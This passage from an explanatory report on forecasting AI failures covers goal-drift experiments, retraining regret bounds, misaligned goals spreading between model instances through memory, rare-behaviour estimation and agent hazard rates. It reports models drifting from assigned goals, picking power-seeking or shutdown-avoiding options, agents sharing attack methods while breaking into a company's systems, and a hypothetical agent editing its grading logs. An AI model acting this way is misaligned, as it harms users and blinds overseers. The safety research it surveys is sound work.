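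When the prompt simply told agents to maximise profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the goals reversed, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Calling the goal the agent's "one and only" goal in the prompt reduced drift significantly in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the context.

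Newer models did much better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the original pressure, now tended to drift further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. In a harder version, where the agent had to change goals partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Several others put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones.

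The ranking is uncertain because all the handovers in the first of these experiments used the same drifting run, and each model had only ten attempts. Results in a simulated emergency room also differed from those in the fund. But the difference between the two fund tests is large enough to matter. A developer could have tested Qwen3-235B for 30 steps, found no drift, and then deployed it to take over work from a weaker agent. A shorter test would not have helped much either. When Menon and colleagues gave models a user message that directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two that resisted drift.

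### The case for frequent retraining

Even if every change puts a model's test record in doubt, frequent retraining may be better than leaving the model alone when stakes are low, meaning that no single decision matters much. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), has argued that developers can then keep retraining the model on the cases it meets. It may do badly for a while after each shift, but it then adapts, and the total harm from these periods stays small. Nobody has to predict the shift or limit its size.

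The claim concerns *regret*, which is the total loss of a system that learns as it runs, minus the total loss of a comparison model. Here the comparison is an *aligned* model, one that makes the decisions people would want. Let $T$ be the number of decisions, $\rho$ the most that any one decision can cost, and $k$ the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. The goal is for regret to be at most of order

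$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The argument starts by breaking the total into single decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of everything that happens if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model makes all the later decisions. Let $y_t$ be the system's actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned model's. If an aligned model takes over after $y_t$, its next output is $y_{t+1}^*$, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. Neighbouring terms therefore cancel in the sum:

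$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right].$$

The left side is the total regret. Each term on the right is the amount that one decision, on a case that actually occurred, adds to that total, and no term is larger than $\rho$. If the training signal measures these amounts correctly, retraining directly optimizes their sum.

The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from a standard result about learning by small corrections. Take $k = 1$, so that the model learns from each case before it meets the next. Let $\theta_t$ be its weights, $\theta^*$ those of the comparison model, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss. Each correction subtracts $\eta g_t$ from the weights, where $\eta$ is a step size. The squared distance to the comparison model then changes as follows:

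$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

A loss is *convex* if its graph is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. For a convex loss, the model's excess loss at step $t$ is at most $g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$. A large excess loss therefore brings the model closer to $\theta^*$, apart from the small last term, and it can only come so much closer. If the starting distance is at most $D$ and the gradients are never longer than $G$, adding up all the steps gives

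$$\text{regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2} = DG\sqrt{T} \quad\text{for } \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}.$$

The cases here need not come from one distribution, or from any distribution at all. This is a great advantage over bounds that require a limit on drift.

### When the bound becomes vacuous

The delay makes a large difference. Suppose $T$ is a million decisions, so $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, and the unknown constant in the bound is 1. The worst possible total loss is $\rho T$, or $1{,}000{,}000\rho$.

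| Delay before retraining ($k$) | Bound on regret | Share of the worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 decisions | $100{,}000\rho$ | 10% |
| 1,000 decisions | $1{,}000{,}000\rho$ | 100% |
| 10,000 decisions | $10{,}000{,}000\rho$ | 1,000% |

The bound is vacuous until the number of decisions $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which is 10,000 for a delay of $k = 100$ and 100 million for a delay of $k = 10{,}000$.

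With a convex loss and a fixed comparison model, developers can get a tighter bound by running $k$ copies of the model in turn, so that each copy has learned from its last case before its next one arrives. Each copy makes $T/k$ decisions and has regret of order $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total regret is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. For a delay of 10,000, this gives a bound of order $100{,}000\rho$ instead of a vacuous one.

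Even 10% is a weak guarantee for a system that rarely fails. If each of the assistant's failures adds 1 to its loss, a regret of $100{,}000\rho$ allows 100,000 more failures in a million cases than the comparison model has, whereas the test record implied 2,000 in total. With a delay of 100, the assistant must handle 2.5 billion cases before the original bound falls to 0.2% of them. If the comparison model also fails, the bound allows the assistant that many more failures.

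The main gap in the proof is that it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Their gradient can point away from the comparison model, so updating on a large loss need not bring the weights any closer to it. Christiano acknowledges this, but replies that the right comparison is with the best model training can find, and that if training falls short of the optimum, it does so for aligned and unaligned models alike. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this, and he was prepared to change his mind if others weren't. This is a reasonable argument for expecting retraining to work, but it doesn't give a numerical bound on a deployed network's failures.

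### Failures that the training signal misses

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) propose an *alignment drift hypothesis* that points in the opposite direction. Under this hypothesis, when developers repeatedly choose changes using fixed, unreliable metrics, the failures those metrics miss accumulate.

The metrics miss some failures. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated settings, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. They found that the remedies reduced or eliminated the bad behaviour on the usual test questions, such as how to make money quickly, but that it returned when the prompts were altered to resemble the original training data. A developer who relied on the usual questions would have judged the remedy successful and released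 the model.

Metrics can also go out of date. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to match people's ratings of research ideas. In a second round of ratings, newly selected AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. But an unchanged control idea gained 0.44 points, so people were probably rating more generously. After adjusting for this, the difference was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Because the interval includes a real improvement and the adjustment relies on a single control idea, the study is better evidence that an apparent gain can be illusory than that quality declined.

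Neither result shows that hidden faults accumulate. If updates add and remove them at random, the total may stay roughly level. It will tend to rise if the changes that improve the score also tend to add hidden faults, as in the Qwen experiment, where the version with the higher task score was less safe. The faults must also stay hidden long enough to build up, but users complain, auditors devise new tests, and developers can return to an earlier version. The total therefore depends more on how unreliable the metrics are, and how long they stay fixed, than on the number of changes.

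Suppose each update to the assistant adds 0.01 percentage points of failures that no grader notices. Over a million decisions, retraining every 10,000 decisions means 100 updates, which raise the true failure rate by one percentage point while the measured rate stays at 0.2%. Retraining every 100 decisions means 10,000 updates, and if each did the same harm, nearly every answer would end up wrong. Smaller updates would presumably each do less harm, but shortening the delay, which improves Christiano's bound, also gives hidden faults more opportunities to enter.

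These failures don't contradict the regret bound, which covers only losses that the training signal registers. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, which he recognises developers won't have. He proposes low-stakes alignment as a way to isolate the problem of finding a good one. He also warns that a world in which every decision is small could still deteriorate in a thousand steps that people don't understand. The two positions are therefore close, and differ over how much of the harm the training signal would register in practice.

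They also differ over whether a failure leaves time to correct it. The bound is proportional to $\rho$, the cost of the worst decision, however rare such decisions are. Suppose almost all the assistant's failures cost 1, but it can also delete the only copy of a customer's records, at a cost of 10,000. With a delay of 100, the bound rises from 100,000 to a billion. Christiano's definition of low stakes rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, since retraining would come too late. An assistant that answers questions about documents, with people grading a sample, plausibly meets his conditions. An agent that can edit the logs its developers use for grading doesn't meet them, because one action could both do lasting harm and keep it out of the training signal.

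### Misalignment that begins after release

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model with long-term memory can pass an honest test at release and become misaligned later without any retraining. One instance of the model might occasionally form an unwanted goal and write a note that makes later instances more likely to share it. A goal that involves influencing the future gives the instance a reason to write such notes, so these goals may spread more readily than others. Auditors can build an artificial memory of the same size before release, but they can't easily reproduce months in which some notes survived and others didn't. The essay calls the risk speculative and says there were no clear concrete examples at the time.

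A simple model of contagion shows why a test at release would miss this. Suppose that one session in 100,000 develops the goal on its own, and that each affected session passes it to $R$ later sessions on average. If $R$ is 0.9, each original case eventually leads to ten in total, and the problem stays rare. If $R$ is 1.1, the number of new cases per round of transmission grows 117-fold after 50 rounds, and keeps growing until something stops it. A test of 10,000 separate sessions has about a 10% chance of containing an original case, and it can't measure $R$ because the sessions can't affect one another.

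Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a later post, calls this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers. It considered the outcome still quite unlikely with then-current models, which weren't reliable or stealthy enough. A misaligned goal could spread between instances through shared code, the internet or tampering with other instances' instructions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies the same concern to models whose only aim is to score well, since that aim may turn into more ambitious ones during deployment. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* describes a related argument about populations of AI systems. As AI takes over more roles, people lose influence over which systems thrive, and so lose the ability to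 favour those that benefit humans.

There is little direct evidence. Redwood Research cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The trait spread through public posts, with little sign of a long-term plan. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, a 2026 post by a research fellow working with staff of the UK AI Security Institute, describes two more recent incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents shared methods of attack through code repositories and message boards while breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, an agent kept an unwanted goal even after the system had several times replaced the agent's full history with a summary. These incidents show that channels for passing on traits exist, but the agents were working on test tasks and mostly passed on methods and assumptions.

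The post also describes tests that place a model partway through a run that has already gone wrong and record whether it continues, corrects or ignores the bad behaviour. Preliminary results suggest that leading models sometimes continue it. These tests use the same design as the fund experiment in which models inherited drift, and they measure something closer to $R$ than ordinary tests do. But a model may recognise that someone else wrote its supposed history, or may treat the exercise as role-play, so the rate at which it continues bad behaviour in a test could differ from the rate in use.

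Developers can monitor the messages, memory files or shared code that the goal has to pass through, although according to the post they will probably leave some channels unwatched because of cost and privacy. They can also delete memories, return the model to its original state, or have a copy without access to the shared memory check the others' work. In the contagion model, any measure that brings $R$ from 1.1 to below 1 prevents sustained growth, even if it doesn't stop the original cases.

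A developer may argue instead that because earlier releases showed no such spread, the next, slightly more capable one probably won't either. Redwood Research considers this somewhat reasonable if the earlier deployments were representative of the next. But each new release is likely to be better at planning and concealment, the abilities that would make spread possible.

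## Models of error as a random process

Developers can rarely test a model on a billion queries, or watch an agent work for months, before they release it. They can instead use a *random-process model*, which treats failures as generated by a probability rule with a few unknown numbers. They estimate those numbers from a short record, then calculate what the rule implies for a much longer one.

Under the simplest rule, every case fails independently with the same probability $q$. The expected number of failures in $n$ cases is then $nq$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{nq(1-q)}$. For the assistant, this gives the earlier forecast of 2,000 failures in a million cases, with a standard deviation of about 45. If the developers knew $q$ was exactly 0.2%, they could be 95% confident of seeing between about 1,910 and 2,090 failures. Allowing for sampling error in the measured rate widens that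 range to about 1,200 to 3,100. Both ranges assume that one failure doesn't make others more likely.

The same rule covers failures too rare to appear in testing. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ cases is $1-(1-q)^n$. If a dangerous answer has a probability of one in a million, a test of 10,000 cases has only a 1% chance of revealing it, while a million cases in use have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Even large tests have this problem. OpenAI does not expect its deployment simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour 50 times rarer, at one in 10 million, would still occur about 100 times a day.

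### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

A single $q$ does not capture the differences between queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, give each query its own *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled output shows a specified unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request for instructions to make a poison gas 99% of the time and gives the instructions 1% of the time, the request's elicitation probability is 1%. Developers can use this probability to see how close a query came to causing a failure, while a single output shows only whether it did.

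At scale, a few queries can account for most of the failures. Suppose that the queries are of three kinds:

| Kind of query | Share of queries | Elicitation probability | Expected failures in a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| Risky | 0.09% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Worst | 0.01% | 1 in 2 | 50 |

Nearly all the failures come from 100 queries in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, so the developers need to know how high the elicitation probabilities go among queries they have not tested.

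Jones and colleagues use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. They assume the shape called Gumbel and fit it as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test queries.
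2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ but has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores can never produce a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each with the share of test queries that score at least as high, which is $1/m$ for the highest, $2/m$ for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
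5. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, set the share to $1/n$, solve for the score, and convert it back to a probability.

Solving for the score in step 5 gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Since $-\ln p = e^{-\psi}$, the forecast satisfies

$$-\ln p = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. That factor is below 1, so $p$ rises.

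For example, suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest has $10^{-4}$. The exponent is multiplied by two thirds between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries has the same effect, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. Even if the model never misbehaved in testing, the developers would have reason to expect that some query could make it misbehave fairly reliably.

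The forecast depends heavily on a few numbers. If the riskiest test query had a failure probability of $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, about a third as much, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

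In their first tests, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. They then forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, the share of queries above a set elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one failure if each query receives one answer. This chance can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

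A second set of tests concerned harmful choices by the model itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. The queries in these tests were 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities.

The test sets had between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were.

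They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it. The table gives the average error of both methods as a factor, so an error of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, misuse | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set level, misuse | 6 | 11,000 |
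| Share of queries above a set level, harmful choices | 11 | 13,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, misuse | 20 | 320 |

The bell curve did worse because it fits the middle of the data, where most queries are, and extrapolates the tail from that fit. Underestimates are the dangerous errors in a safety forecast, and the bell curve underestimated the figure for the riskiest misuse query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

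The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average, even though 72% were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These misses are less alarming than they sound, since many of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be in the 28%.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that forecasts for the riskiest system prompt had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. That average includes questions on which some system prompt in the test set had already led the model to favour the harmful option. On the other questions, where a developer would most want a forecast, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, a much smaller advantage.

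All these forecasts assume that queries in deployment resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment sets from the same pool and changed only the number of queries. They point out that attackers may adapt to the model and people may find new uses for it.

Some shifts would do limited damage. If every kind of risky query becomes ten times as common, the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about as risky as the riskiest of a million was before. In the example above, the forecast rises from 1.7% to 6.5%. A new kind of query is a much bigger problem. If someone publishes a prompt that makes the model fail half the time, and it soon makes up one in 10,000 queries, the old test set would have given no sign of it. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live queries as well, which would at least add new kinds of query to the data once people started using them.

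### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

The method requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and small probabilities take many outputs to measure. Estimating $p$ with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about $100/p$ outputs, or a million if $p$ is 0.0001. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one exact harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities, but that calculation excludes outputs that give the same instructions in other words.

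Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by measuring how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per query. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

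They then estimated these probabilities with far fewer answers, using *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make a less safe version, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{M(o_i)}{M'(o_i)}\,B(o_i).$$

Here $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are the sampled answers, $M(o_i)$ and $M'(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to an answer, and $B(o_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio works like the density ratio in the earlier examples, with answers in place of inputs. Suppose that the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and that the original model is a thousandth as likely to give each of them. Then 500 samples from the altered model contain about 50 harmful answers, each counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001.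 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer.

In tests on harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, the estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, and left out queries for which none of the 10,000 was harmful. This check supports estimates down to about 0.0001, but the method also produced estimates as low as five in a trillion, which are too low to check this way. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it uses a language model to classify answers as harmful, so that model's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

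Their results also suggest that the assumption of similar queries is fragile. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For Llama-3.1-8B, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an elicitation probability of about one in eight million. The most effective rewording, with essentially the same meaning, had a probability of 28%. If users start phrasing their requests differently, the highest elicitation probabilities could change by orders of magnitude.

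Angell and colleagues found that estimates on one set of queries predicted the highest risks on another. If a share $F$ of queries has an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds that threshold is $1 - F^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded requests, and their forecasts agreed well with the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request were almost certainly in both groups. The split is a reasonable test of the arithmetic but provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

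In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model's scores for each possible next token with those of a less safe version, in varying proportions. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request, using blends where harmful answers are common. They found that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increases, so they extend the line to a share of 1. If the rate is 10% at a share of 0.6 and 1% at 0.8, the estimate for the original model is 0.1%.

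This took up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, Pernice and Aranguri measured how well each method separated requests that the model sometimes obeyed from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts, which a method can do perfectly even if all its probabilities are ten times too high. They also tested only one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and warn that the straight line may not appear elsewhere.

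Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't have to build an unsafe version of it. Their method periodically pauses generation and gives more of the remaining samples to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It keeps a weight for each answer so that the final probability is still correct.

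In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that physicists use to simulate unlikely events. The method repeatedly cuts off a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual texts. It then corrects for this bias. The researchers used it to estimate how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes something hard to read. They chose that model partly because they could generate millions of samples from it, and they expect applying such methods to commercial models will take wide collaboration.

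### Estimates without access to the model's internals

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour from a model's answers alone, which is useful because outside researchers usually can't alter a commercial model. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, makes small changes to them, and keeps only the changed prompts that still meet that group's cut-off. Repeating these steps expresses one small probability as a product of larger ones. If each of three rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, and 30% of the last group exceeds the limit of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03%.

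They applied this to extremely long answers in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to endless repetition in the ten open-weight ones. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate. But the probabilities apply to artificial prompts, which the method builds by using another language model to turn random numbers into words. Eshra and colleagues state that their results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The estimates also varied greatly with the choice of prompt distribution. They are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for forecasting failures in use.

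A more ambitious aim is to estimate the probability of a failure without producing an example of one. The method in Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* models how the activity in each layer of a network varies across inputs, and uses this to work out the distribution in the next layer, continuing up to the output. In the paper's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-40}$.

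That answer depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the features always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100. When the Alignment Research Center described the idea in 2024, the method had not outperformed importance sampling in the center's experiments. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, compared methods on a simpler problem, estimating the chance that a model's most likely next token is a particular rare one. According to Pernice and Aranguri, importance sampling again performed best.

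### Success rates on longer tasks

So far, each query has been a separate chance to fail, but in a long task one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. Suppose the assistant must answer every question in a series correctly, and each answer has an independent 0.2% chance of being wrong. It will then complete a series of 346 answers half the time, and a series of 1,000 about 14% of the time.

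The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard rate. Like a radioactive atom, an agent then has a half-life $h$, and its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

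Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, then fits a curve to each agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. So $t$ in Ord's formula is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent runs.

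With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard would make the 80% horizon 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

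He argued that a constant hazard is natural to expect if a task is a long chain of steps and an agent can't recover from failing any of them, because its success rate then falls exponentially with the task's length. But he claimed only that this pattern roughly fitted one set of 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and he noticed that people didn't follow it. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their rate was still above 20%.

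### A hazard that declines

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with the *Weibull* curve, which adds one number, the shape $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the constant-hazard formula. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard is highest at the start and then declines. Ord was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. Values of $k$ were mostly near 0.6 for AI agents, with little change over the years, and about 0.37 for people.

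The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks.

| | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Typical AI agent ($k=0.6$) | Human value ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a six-minute task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a one-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

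Compared with a constant hazard that gives the same success rate at one hour, a declining hazard gives a higher success rate on longer tasks and a lower one on shorter tasks. If the one-hour rate is 50%, an agent that has got through the first hour has a 50% chance of getting through the second under a constant hazard, and a 70% chance with a $k$ of 0.6. At eight hours, the success rate with a $k$ of 0.6 is more than 20 times the rate under a constant hazard.

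The bottom row is better read as a warning about extrapolation than as a forecast. The human curve implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take a twenty-fifth of a second, which is faster than anyone can react. A curve can fit success rates reasonably well on tasks of minutes and hours but give absurd predictions for much shorter ones.

METR's own curve, the *log-logistic*, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The evidence is weakest at the high success rates that matter most to people who need a reliable agent, and settling the question would take a lot of data on easy tasks. By the rule of three, showing a success rate of at least 99% at one task length takes about 300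 independent tasks without a failure, and METR's original set had 170 tasks of all lengths.

The choice between a constant hazard and a $k$ of 0.6 is easier to test. About 100 independent six-minute tasks would usually be enough to tell apart success rates of 93% and 84%.

The cause of a declining hazard is less clear. Agents might recover from mistakes, or become less likely to fail once they have understood a task. But the same pattern can appear when every task has a constant hazard, if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half its tasks, and a 10% chance for the other half. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and about 22% of eight-hour tasks, and almost all of its eight-hour successes are on the easier kind. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 50% success rate at one hour would imply 0.4% at eight hours. Ord suggested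 a similar explanation for the human results in 2025, with people differing in ability instead of tasks differing in difficulty.

METR's data can't easily separate these explanations, because they compare success across tasks, not when agents fail within a task. Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. It had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he expected its $k$ to be close to the human value. Instead, the estimate was similar to those for other AI agents. He suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to infer much about its shape from.

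### Drifting behaviour as a random walk

A hazard model treats failure as a sudden event. Behaviour might instead worsen gradually, as small changes accumulate until the model does something harmful. The simplest description of this process is a *random walk*, in which a score moves up or down by one at each step with equal probability. After $T$ steps, the score's typical distance from its starting value is $\sqrt{T}$.

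If harm begins at a score of 50, a run of 100 steps has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that score, while a run of 10,000 steps has about a 62% chance, so we could learn almost nothing about long runs from short tests. If something pulls the score back towards its starting point, it may stay below 50 for far longer, so the forecast depends mostly on the strength of that pull.

Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, uses a continuous version, a *diffusion* model, to describe how a language model's reasoning might become more biased or toxic as it builds on its own earlier text. The severity $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to

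$$dx = \left[\alpha x(1-x) - \beta x^2 + \gamma\right]dt + \sigma(x)\,dW.$$

The $\alpha$ term represents self-reinforcing severity, the $\beta$ term the restraining effect of safety training, and the $\gamma$ term bias that appears spontaneously. The last term adds random movement whose size depends on the severity. One can use such an equation to calculate the average time until $x$ first reaches a harmful level.

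Carson argues that severity has a tipping point where $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, returning to near zero when $\alpha$ is smaller and running away towards 1 when $\alpha$ is larger. The equation doesn't support this. Without the random movement, and with $\gamma$ close to zero, severity settles at $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. That level is one third when $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$, one half when they are equal, and two thirds when $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so it rises smoothly through the supposed tipping point.

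Very little evidence also supports the model. Carson chose the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for illustration and did not fit them to the outputs of any language model. He cites an experiment by Shaikh and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning made harmful or biased answers more likely, especially in larger models. That result is consistent with self-reinforcing severity, but also with many other explanations. The goal-drift experiments with simulated investment funds did not test whether behaviour changes like a random walk.

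METR's results don't look much like a random walk. A walk that starts well below the harmful level has almost no chance of reaching it in the first few steps, so its hazard rises before it falls, whereas the hazard for AI agents seems to be highest at the start. This evidence is indirect, because failing at a programming task is different from becoming toxic.

A fairly simple direct test would be to score the severity of every step in many long runs, then check whether the next change depends only on the current score, as the diffusion model requires. Carson acknowledges that this assumption is at best an approximation, because a language model can refer back to anything earlier in its context. Two runs with the same current score may have very different histories, which could affect what the model does next.

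## Where random-process models of error break down

Extreme-value fits, hazard rates and random walks all depend on some version of premise 4, that failures are random enough for a rate to predict totals and worst cases. This premise can be false if failures share a cause, if their distribution changes, if the same input fails every time, or if an attacker or the model itself determines when failures happen. The measured failure rate can then summarize the tests accurately and still be a poor predictor of failures in deployment.

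### Failures with a common cause

Correlation between failures doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the separate probabilities whether or not the cases are related. It changes how far the total can be from that number. If the failures of any two cases have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the total in $n$ cases is

$$nq(1-q)\,[1 + (n-1)r].$$

For the assistant, a failure rate $q$ of 0.2% over a million cases gives a forecast of 2,000 failures. The standard deviation is 45 if $r$ is zero but about 1,400 if $r$ is just 0.001, which is too large for the forecast to be precise.

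Correlation between failures has a much larger effect on worst cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the chance of harm is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, because nine of the ten add no protection.

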